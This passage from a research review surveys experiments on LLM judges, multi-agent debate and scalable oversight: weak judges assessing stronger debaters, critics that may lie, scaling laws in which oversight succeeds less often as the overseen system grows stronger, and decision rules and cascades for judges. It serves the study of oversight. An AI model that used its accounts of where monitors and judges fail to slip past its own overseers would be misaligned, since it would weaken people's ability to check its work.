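| Problems with no mistakes, of 58 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

The improvement is too large and too consistent across runs to be luck, but the single judge was a weak baseline. It was only about three percentage points more accurate than rejecting every answer, which would have been right 70.3% of the time.

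The debate also used 10 to 25 calls per answer, while the single judge used one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the gain reflects these extra calls as well as the exchange. The single judge accepted about 18% of the wrong answers and 52% of the correct ones. To estimate roughly what the extra calls alone might do, suppose that 25 separate calls each had these rates and made their mistakes independently. A majority vote would then accept almost none of the wrong answers and about 59% of the correct ones, which is close to the debate's result. Real calls to one model often repeat the same mistake, so an actual vote would probably accept more wrong answers.

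An experiment could measure what the exchange adds by keeping the five jobs, the number of calls and the acceptance rule, but stopping the copies from reading each other's work. A single call at high reasoning effort would be another useful baseline, because the judge may only have needed more time on each problem.

### Judges that debate each other

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, compared debate with a vote among the same number of judges. They ran seven copies of one model on tasks such as deciding which of two chatbot answers is better. Each copy gave a verdict with reasons, then read the others' verdicts and reasons and judged again. Debate stopped when all seven agreed. If they still disagreed after ten rounds, the majority decided. The table shows, in percentage points, how much debate changed accuracy compared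 with a majority vote without discussion.

| Test set | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench (sports statements) | +0.3 | −4.4 | −7.8 | +0.8 |
| JudgeBench | +2.1 | +0.2 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| LLMBar | +1.0 | +3.6 | +2.3 | +4.1 |
| TruthfulQA | +1.5 | −3.9 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| MLLM-Judge (images) | +1.1 | −0.5 | – | +1.3 |
| JudgeAnything (images) | 0.0 | −0.8 | – | +2.3 |

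Debate did better than the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons and worse in six, but the average gain was only 0.3 points. Most of the differences are smaller than the paper's standard errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most capable of the four models, gained on every set, by 2.1 points on average, while the smaller models lost slightly overall.

Hu and colleagues also prove that debate beats a majority vote under certain assumptions. In the proof, one judge with the correct reading of the task is enough to raise the group's accuracy in every later round. The proof doesn't cover the case where several judges share a wrong reading and win the others over. In practice, discussion can move a group toward the right answer or the wrong one. After two rounds on JudgeBench, the seven copies were mostly either all right or all wrong.

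Debate also takes more model calls than a vote. To limit them, Hu and colleagues stop the debate once the number of correct judges per question has roughly the same distribution from one round to the next. This happened after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than after all ten. But the rule as they describe it counts correct judges, so it needs questions with known answers. A user without known answers would have to choose the number of rounds beforehand on a test set.

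Other results on panels are mixed. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that ChatEval, a panel whose members discuss a response from different points of view, raised the correlation with human ratings by roughly 10–16% over a single judge. Carro and colleagues had panels of three to seven language models deliberate or vote after reading a debate between stronger models, and no arrangement significantly improved accuracy. When panel members were alike, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than a wrong minority corrected its own. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

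### Why debate helps in one case and hurts in another

The experiments with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 differ in at least four ways that could explain their opposite results.

Debater quality is the factor with the clearest evidence. When Bilgin and colleagues replaced the small debaters with copies of GPT-5-mini in the same procedure, average accuracy over the four sets rose from 67.4% to 83.0%. GPT-5-mini alone scored 83.5%, so good debaters removed nearly all of the shortfall but did not make the judge more accurate than it was alone. A capable judge may also depend more on the quality of what it reads. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o judged claims about Covid and the climate better with a strong adviser than with a weak one, while the adviser's strength made little difference to the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

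Assigning a debater to the wrong side probably lowers accuracy in itself. Ng and colleagues made one model defend the wrong verdict in every debate, while the copies of GPT-5.2 were free to agree. Hu and colleagues tried both approaches with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In their own format, where judges choose their verdicts, debate was about four points more accurate than a single judge across five test sets. In an adversarial format, where a judge decides between debaters for and against, debate was about 3.5 points less accurate than a single judge, and did worse on four of the five sets. Hu and colleagues suspect that the adversarial format gives the wrong side an equal chance to persuade. The two formats differ in other ways too, so the assigned sides may not be the whole cause, but weak debaters can't explain the difference because both formats used the same model.

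Whether the judge can check what it reads also matters. A GPT-5.2 judge that doubts an answer to a combinatorics problem can count a small case or redo the calculation. It can't test an invented medical fact this way, which fits the weakness Wang and colleagues found on knowledge tasks. But none of these experiments varies checkability alone, so its share of the effect is unknown.

Compute may explain much of the remaining difference, since six short speeches contain far less text than up to 25 calls to a reasoning model can produce. Studies of debates without a separate judge have tested the effect of compute more directly. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that, across 23 small models, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tests. A majority vote over nine independent answers, which used the same budget as debate, matched it on two of the tests and beat it by 2.3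 points on the third. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate had only a slight average advantage over voting, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) includes a result more favourable to debate, from a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B. On one task, debate among ten copies scored 90%, compared with 86% for a vote without discussion and 85% for a single copy. The task had only 100 items, so the four-point lead over the vote could be chance. The debate also used almost 15 times as many tokens as the single copy.

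For someone who already has a stronger model, it is more useful to compare the debate with a single call to that model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested an 8B model in four kinds of pipeline, including debate. Every configuration was less accurate than a single chain-of-thought answer from the 70B model of the same family.

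## When the debaters are stronger than the judge

Oversight experiments use a judge weaker than the debaters to represent people supervising systems that outperform them. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) studied a simple form of this with human participants, who chatted with an unreliable language model while working on difficult tasks. They did better than the model alone and better than they did without help.

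Ideally, debate with a weak judge should be more accurate than the judge working alone, which means a negative shortfall. It should also be more accurate than the stronger model's own opinion, since otherwise one could just accept that opinion. A more capable judge may evaluate debates better, but it will also do better without them. If its accuracy without debate rises faster than its accuracy with debate, debate adds less even though the verdicts improve.

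### Debates about a hidden text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) created the gap between debaters and judge by hiding information from the judge. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debate, but not the story. Debaters could quote from the story, and a tool showed the judge which quotes matched the text.

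Without help, model judges were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. They reached 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. Human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88% in the same three conditions. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate produced more than half of the accuracy gain that reading the story would have.

GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge, was the most accurate at every level of debater skill when Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to it, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. No judge could know the story in advance, so a stronger judge had little chance to do better without the debate, and its advantage came from reading the arguments better.

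More persuasive debaters also made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. When human judges picked the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the debater arguing for the right one had made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotes.

These results depend on the verified quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without such quotes, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

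### The same comparison with nothing hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether the gains would persist without hidden information. Their nine tasks, with 128 questions each, covered subjects including mathematics, logic and science. In three tasks only the debaters could read an article, while in the others the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and four models served as judges. The table compares debate with the judge answering directly, without the article, and leaves out one task with images that only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge.

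| Judge, roughly from weakest to strongest | Debate when an article is hidden | Debate when nothing is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = .037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = .1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate hurt both the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that Gemini was no weaker than the debaters because it was the same model. On the tasks where an article was normally hidden from the judge, every judge did best when it could read the article.

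Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers therefore also looked at cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges tended to accept the consultant's choice whether or not it was right. After debate, they were much better at spotting a wrong choice but somewhat more likely to reject a right one.

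The model chose correctly on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, so these rejections reduced accuracy. The strongest judge was about equally accurate in both formats, and the weaker judges were less accurate with debate. A weak judge that mostly trusts a good adviser can score well, but it offers little protection when the adviser is wrong.

### Five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles

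The experiments Elasky and colleagues published in May 2026 used newer models and no hidden information. Their critic can agree with the proposed solution, so no model has to defend an answer it judges to be wrong. The code task consists of 976 competitive programming problems, where a solution is correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic task consists of the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a model sees examples of one coloured grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if it matches the expected grid exactly.

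They score the judge by macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect",

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 80%, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.44, the average of 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".

The last column of the table gives the main result, in points of macro-F1 multiplied by 100. The other columns show plain accuracy in percent, calculated from the published error rates. A judge working alone sees the problem and the solution but no arguments. The critic's accuracy is how often it was right to agree or disagree with the solution.

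| Debater / judge | Task | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | Critic | Macro-F1 gain, debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78.3 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 89.3 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 75.8 | 80.8 | 91.7 | 90.9 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 63.0 | 69.7 | 80.7 | 78.1 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83.3 | 81.9 | 83.1 | 79.7 | +1.4 |
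| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 76.3 | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped three pairs and had no detectable effect on the other two, where the data rule out a gain of more than about three to five points. On those three pairs, debate also beat the judge working alone, by 9.6, 15.9 and 17.7 points.

Debate's gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair depends on the prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to build its own test cases. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, consultancy improved by eight points of macro-F1 and debate by about one, which cut the gain from 14.0 to 7.3. The gain across the three pairs therefore ranges from 7 to 16 points.

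On these pairs, most of the benefit came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, wrong approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while wrongful rejections changed little. Wrong approvals are especially harmful if the verdicts are used to train a model, because they reward it for bad answers.

### A critic worth hearing and a judge that checks

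Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says.

The table shows that in the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge alone. In the other two, the gpt-oss critic was less accurate than its judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair was barely better. In all five pairs, the debater was better than the judge at solving the problems, and was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so neither difference predicts where debate helps.

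The researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and note whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the code or deriving the rule. In the three successful pairs, judges did so in 78–100% of the sampled verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. For the smaller Qwen judge, the rate fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one. These two judges tended to summarise the critic's objection and rely on it without testing it.

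One programming problem is to construct a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The critic pointed out that a program written to solve it accepted totals that are too small for any tree. The larger Qwen judge then worked through a three-node case that neither debater had tried and found that the program failed. Without the critic, the judge had approved the same program after rerunning the problem's examples and one trivial case.

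The gpt-oss judge did much worse with a valid objection. The critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero. The judge responded with a table of results in which the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not actually have, and approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

The evidence for checking is weaker than the evidence for the critic's advantage. Claude Opus did all the labelling, and no human verified a sample. The gpt-oss judge's accuracy also hardly changed when its checking rate fell sharply, so the label may partly reflect how the judge wrote up its verdict. Finally, the two conditions held together in three pairs and failed together in two, so the experiment can't show whether either is enough alone.

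Checking also helps only if the judge can do it properly. The larger Qwen judge once rejected a correct program that both debaters had endorsed, citing a bug that a line in the program already prevented. Kenton and colleagues found that asking their older judge models to reason before answering tended to lower accuracy or make no difference. They suspect that the judges then relied on their own poor reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments.

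Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs can't establish a general law and call their explanation a hypothesis that their experiments support. The two conditions may also be proxies for general capability, because the successful pairs were the most capable.

On the three successful pairs, the judge's accuracy after a debate was within three points of the critic's, so adopting the critic's opinion would have worked about as well as holding a debate and asking the judge. That would defeat the purpose of oversight if the critic might be lying, but these critics had no reason to lie, because their instructions rewarded a correct assessment. The experiments show that a weak judge can make use of an honest critic, but not whether it would resist one that lies.

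### One critique or a better judge

When Elasky and colleagues removed every speech after the critic's first message, the judge's verdict stayed the same on 94–99% of problems in the successful pairs, and macro-F1 did not change measurably. In the larger Qwen pair, full debate used about 60,000 tokens and cost an estimated 5.9 cents per problem, not counting the original solution. A single critique followed by a verdict used about 31,000 tokens and cost 2.1 cents, compared with 1.6 cents for the judge alone. The rebuttals might still be useful for training, but the experiment didn't test this.

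The gain doesn't seem to come from extra computation alone. Adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended a separate solution, did not significantly improve results for the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

The most direct evidence on judge strength comes from a rerun of the larger Qwen pair's code debates. The researchers kept every solution and speech but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written them. The figures are macro-F1 scores multiplied by 100, obtained with the original prompt.

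| What the judge reads | 35B judge | 122B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| Solution and one-sided defence | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| Solution and one critique | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Full debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |

The better judge scored 14 points higher than the smaller one when working alone, but almost no higher when it could read the critic. As a result, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, and to a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler prompt. The critic's quality seems to have limited the judges' accuracy in these debates, and even the smaller judge was good enough to reach that limit.

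The smaller judge with one critique also beat the larger judge alone by 4.5 points. So a designer who can make only one call to the larger model may do better to use it as a critic than as the judge. This comparison covers one pair of models and one task, and part of the difference could come from the prompts, since the judge's prompt was worded more sceptically than the critic's.

### People and models after the same kind of debate

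In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested people and models as judges on 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical topics such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements in three rounds of up to 100 words per side. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate, so the accuracy of their first choices is the judge-alone accuracy. The whole study includes 507 human judgments, from five experiments, and over 75,000 model judgments.

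The table shows accuracy in percent, for models without any instruction about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | .068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 62.8 | .17 |
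| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 58.6 | .48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | below .01 |

The human result comes from 92 people, of whom 19 moved from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 moved the other way. Their accuracy started below 50% because the researchers balanced the sample so that about half held a false belief about the general topic, for example, that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Consultancy, tested on 80 other people, left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after) but made people much more confident.

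The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is a poor score on a question with two options. With 92 people, one standard error is about five points, so the final accuracy isn't clearly above chance. It was also only 8.9 points higher than after consultancy, and the standard error of that difference is nearly eight points. Accuracy was somewhat better when the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took the majority answer, rising from 43.1% to 62.5%.

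Most of the models had less to gain. GPT-5.2 improved by 5.6 points, the only significant gain among the eight. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6.3 points, though this could be chance (p = .068). Its accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. The model judgments come from only 100 pairs of statements, each shown with the arguments in both orders, so the p-values may somewhat overstate the evidence.

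The open models did worse largely because they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first, and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A judge with a bias this strong can't benefit much from a debate, however good the arguments are.

Carro and colleagues also used prompts to try to give model judges the false beliefs that some of the people held. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. The prompt told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The models may therefore have differed in which instruction they followed rather than in how well they judged the arguments.

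### Whether the results conflict

The two 2026 papers reach opposite conclusions about weak model judges, but the judge gets different kinds of help in each paper's debates.

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic gives the judge its actual opinion of the solution. If that opinion is usually right, the judge can improve just by giving it weight. Carro and colleagues instead assign each debater a side, so one always argues for the truth and the other against it, and their disagreement gives the judge no information. Opus 4.5 may well be able to identify the true statement, but the judge can infer which one it is only from the quality of the arguments.

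Judges could also check more in the code and logic tasks than in the debates about technology. The technology debates had no verified quotes, so the side with the false statement could invent a history, as Khan and colleagues had warned. That may be one reason why people reached 88% accuracy in the story debates but only 57.6% in the technology debates.

Finally, most of the proprietary models were already highly accurate before the debate. A judge that starts at 92% accuracy can gain little from a debate and can still lose accuracy if the wrong side persuades it. Carro and colleagues don't report how accurate Opus 4.5 was on the same statements, so we can't tell whether it had a useful advantage over each judge.

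The results are therefore compatible. Carro and colleagues compare theirs to the two pairs for which Elasky and colleagues found no benefit, and tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between debaters and judge is moderate, as in the 2024 results with nothing hidden. GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss fit that idea, but people also gained, and the gap was presumably largest for them. Running the critic format on the technology statements with the same judges would show how much the assigned sides matter.

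### As the gap grows

These experiments each test a few gaps between judge and debater. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap widens. It treats oversight as a game between the overseer and the system it oversees, and rates each player's skill at that game with an Elo score, as in chess. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below its opponent is expected to win about one game in eleven.

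A player's oversight score rises with its general capability, but only within a certain range. Below that range the player can't do the task at all, and above it further capability makes no difference. A more capable judge may therefore help a lot in one task and not at all in another. Engels fitted curves of this shape to four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a game called Wargames. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a fixed gap in capability between the overseer and the system it oversees, but success became less likely in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

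One response is to keep each gap small. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Smaller gaps make each stage safer but require more stages, and a failure at one stage can undermine all the later ones. If five stages each succeeded 95% of the time, independently, the chain would succeed only 77% of the time. The best number of stages depends on how quickly success falls as the gap widens. Engels calculates this number numerically and, in some cases, derives an exact formula.

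## How far the judge's score should decide the outcome

A system can use a judge's scores to return the highest-scoring answer, overrule a majority vote, send a case to a better judge, or reward a model in training. The harm done by the judge's mistakes depends partly on how the system uses the scores. Two short calculations show how a fairly reliable judge can still produce poor results.

Suppose a system makes five judgments on the way to its answer, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. If each judgment is right 90% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the chance of a right answer is

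0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. To reach 90%, each judgment would have to be right about 98% of the time. The independence assumption matters a lot here. If all the mistakes fall on the same hard cases, the answer is right 90% of the time, and if they never coincide, only 50%. (An argument tree doesn't chain its judgments like this, because other scores can outweigh a bad one.)

Now suppose a judge accepts 85% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones, and only a fifth of the answers it sees are correct. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 170 of the 200 correct ones and 120 of the 800 wrong ones. Its precision is therefore

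170 / (170 + 120) ≈ 0.59.

The same judge would reach 85% precision if half the answers were correct, as in the balanced sets of claims from the argument-tree experiments. A test on balanced data can therefore make a judge look much safer than it will be on hard problems, where most proposed answers may be wrong. To reach 90% precision when a fifth of the answers are correct, this judge would have to accept no more than about 2.4% of the wrong ones.

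### One judge under different decision rules

In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) kept the judge and the candidate answers fixed and varied the rule for choosing an answer. They took questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from more than one document. Each question had four candidate answers from versions of a model with 3 billion parameters. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-7B with its reasoning turned off.

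The table shows the percentage of correct answers under each rule. For the last column, the researchers fixed the evidence rule in advance and tested it once on new questions.

| Rule | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA, 30 new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first candidate | 55.4 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 55.8 | 15.3 | 20.0 |
| Judge's choice | 56.8 | 15.7 | 10.0 |
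| Evidence rule | 58.2 | 17.3 | 26.7 |

On HotpotQA, the evidence rule returns the majority answer by default. An answer has an evidence certificate if its exact wording appears in the retrieved documents. The judge's choice replaces the majority answer only if the judge's choice has a certificate and the majority answer doesn't. If neither has one, the system can use a new answer from a separate model call, as long as that answer has a certificate. GSM8K has no documents to quote, so the system returns an answer that the extra call has derived and checked. If that call gives no usable result, the system returns the majority answer.

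On the 30 new questions, letting the judge decide produced three fewer correct answers than majority vote (10 points), while the evidence rule produced two more (6.7 points). Zhang and colleagues conclude that limiting what a judge may overrule can matter more than making it more accurate. But with so few questions, the evidence rule's advantage over majority vote could easily be chance (p = .5), and its advantage over the judge's choice is also uncertain (p = .0625). The larger sets give better evidence that the rule beats majority vote (p = .036 on GSM8K and .031 on HotpotQA), though its lead over the judge's choice is not statistically significant on either.

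The comparison also changes more than the judge's authority, because the evidence rule can return an answer that no candidate gave. On GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues' version of the rule doesn't use the judge's preference, so its gain comes from solving the problem again. On the 30 new questions, the rule replaced the majority answer eight times, four with the judge's choice and four with a newly derived answer. The researchers don't say which replacements produced the two extra correct answers. The test would have been fairer if the other rules had also had access to the derived answers.

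The certificate takes little computation to check, but it has obvious gaps. A correct answer has no certificate if the documents word it differently, such as "the United States" when the majority answer is "America", and a wrong answer can have one because the documents mention it in some other connection. The system can turn a correct majority answer into a mistake only if both problems occur on the same question, which didn't happen on any of the 30 new questions.

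Restricting a judge this tightly makes sense when it is barely more accurate than a majority vote. With a much stronger judge, the same restriction can let wrong answers stand, as it did in the debates by Bilgin and colleagues, where GPT-5-mini couldn't overrule a wrong answer that all the debaters shared. Letting the judge overrule the majority improves accuracy only if the judge is right more often than the majority on the questions where they disagree. A designer can check this on questions with known answers before deciding how much the judge may overrule.

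### Making the judge answer first

Another way to limit mistakes is to have the judge solve the task before it sees the candidate answer. The system then accepts the candidate only if the two answers match. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) calls this commit-first judging and finds that none of 24 default configurations from eight widely used evaluation frameworks use it.

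In one of Gozel's experiments, an ordinary judge accepted candidates that had passed every visible test but failed a hidden set. The judge found the defective line and described what it did, but cited that line as a reason for a perfect score. With commit-first judging, this happened in 0 of 96 cases in each of two runs.

The rule accepts only answers that match the judge's own, so the pipeline can't be more accurate than its judge, and the shortfall can't be negative. The rule also rejects any correct answer that the judge failed to find, and it needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers. A more capable judge isn't always the safer choice, since in Gozel's tests a smaller judge solved one task that the frontier judge got wrong.

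*OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses fixed rules to flag suspicious scores, such as points for an empty output. A second judge from a different model family then reads the task, the record of what the agent did, the agent's output, and the first judge's score and reasons. It can cancel the score or leave it unchanged.

Because the second judge can't raise a score, this check reduces wrong approvals but can't correct an unfair rejection. That is a reasonable trade when most answers are wrong, as in the calculation with 59% precision. The check is weaker because the second judge reads the first one's reasons, which may lead it to repeat the mistake.

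### What a better judge adds in other pipelines

How much a better judge helps also depends on how much its verdict can change the outcome. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a system measures how strongly each word in a question affects a model's answer, and the judge only identifies which words the answer doesn't really depend on. The model then answers again while the system blocks the most influential of those words. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, in percent.

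| | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 72.3 | 86.5 |
| Most influential word blocked, no judge | 44.2 | 67.9 |
| Self-judging | 81.2 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.6 as judge | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judge | 83.0 | 87.7 |

Without a judge, the system often blocks a necessary word, such as a number, and accuracy falls sharply. Having the small model act as its own judge prevents this. Using a stronger judge instead adds only 1.5 to 1.8 points to Qwen's accuracy and changes Gemma's by at most 0.1 points.

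The judges usually chose the same word, so a better judge would have had little to correct. With self-judging, the system blocked a word on 92% of GSM8K questions for Qwen but on only 16% for Gemma, which left the judge even less influence over Gemma's answers. The gain for Qwen may also be partly noise. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the self-judged version five times on 300 questions with random sampling, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

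A judge's score can also be accurate but redundant. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied process scores, which rate how an AI agent worked rather than only what it produced. The agents wrote software tests to detect a known bug. A good test had to fail on the faulty code, pass once the bug was fixed, and still fail after an unrelated change. Five judges rated the same 1,255 records of agents at work, without seeing the correct fix or the final result.

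The researchers measured how well the scores separated good tests from bad ones, using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen good test ranks above a randomly chosen bad one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The researchers then measured how much each score added to what a developer already knows, namely whether the test ran and failed on the faulty code, and what the work cost. The last column also treats simple facts about the agent's behaviour, such as how many files it read, as known.

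| Judge | AUC of the score alone | Gain over outcome and cost | Gain when behaviour counts are also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.642 | +0.014 | +0.010 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.676 | +0.020 | +0.006 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.665 | +0.023 | +0.008 |
| Qwen3 14B with reasoning | 0.700 | +0.018 | +0.010 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.728 | +0.050 | +0.020 |

Only the 32B judge clearly added information beyond outcome and cost, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.013 to 0.095. Counting could provide most of that gain, and once the counts were included, the interval for the remaining gain just reached zero. Letting the 14B judge reason made its score more accurate on its own but no more useful when combined with the other information. All five judges belong to one model family, so judges from other families may not improve at the same size.

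A judge can look better than it is when its input includes information the pipeline already uses. When the 32B judge was given the result of whether the test had failed on the faulty code, the AUC of its score alone rose by 0.103. But the developer already had that result, so much of the apparent improvement came from repeating it. Someone comparing judges for a pipeline should therefore look at how much each adds to the information already in use.

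### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

If a cheap judge's confidence shows which of its verdicts are likely to be wrong, a system can pay for a stronger judge only in those cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested such a cascade. JEV is a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability for each possible label, with no written explanation. It cost about $0.04 per thousand judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra, and had a median response time of 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds for Astra.

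JEV and GPT-6 both scored 92.5% on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 93.1%. In general, JEV did about as well as GPT-6 when the judge could reach a verdict from the text alone, and worse when the judge had to work something out.

In the cascade, JEV compares each pair of answers in both orders and averages the probabilities it gives each answer. If its preferred answer averages at least 0.9, JEV's verdict stands. Otherwise GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's output, and GPT-6's verdict replaces JEV's. For example, probabilities of 0.97 and 0.89 for the same answer average 0.93, so the system accepts JEV's verdict. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 average 0.775, so the pair goes to GPT-6.

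Li and colleagues chose the 0.9 threshold using 96 labelled pairs, then tested it on 1,610 others. The first two rows of the table show the results of that test. The last two rows come from a later live test on new kinds of questions, with a separate threshold for each. Accuracy is in percent.

| Test set | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Pairs sent to GPT-6 | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
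|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, 400 pairs | 78.2 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, answers by Claude, 170 pairs | 70.9 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 89% | 91% |

Across the first two sets, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of the cost. It sent 31.5% of the pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of those JEV got wrong. The savings were much smaller where JEV was least accurate than where it was already accurate.

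The cascade's lead over GPT-6 on RewardBench may not be real. A member of the research team rechecked disputed items without seeing the original labels or the judges' answers. With the corrected labels, GPT-6 scored three points higher than JEV on a subset of 400 RewardBench pairs. Some of JEV's apparent improvements over GPT-6 may therefore be labeling errors. It is safer to conclude that the cascade roughly matches GPT-6 for less money.

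Choosing the threshold on too few examples can be costly. When the stronger judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 96 pairs led to a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench compared with GPT-5.6 alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs were from JudgeBench. For the live test, Li and colleagues used 100 labelled pairs from each new set and a stricter rule:

d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02.

Here d is the cascade's accuracy minus the stronger judge's on the labelled pairs, s is the standard deviation of that difference across pairs, and n is the number of pairs. The rule requires a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss to stay within two points. On PPE, the cascade lost exactly two points at a threshold of 0.9, but the pessimistic estimate was 4.3 points, so the rule required raising the threshold to 0.95.

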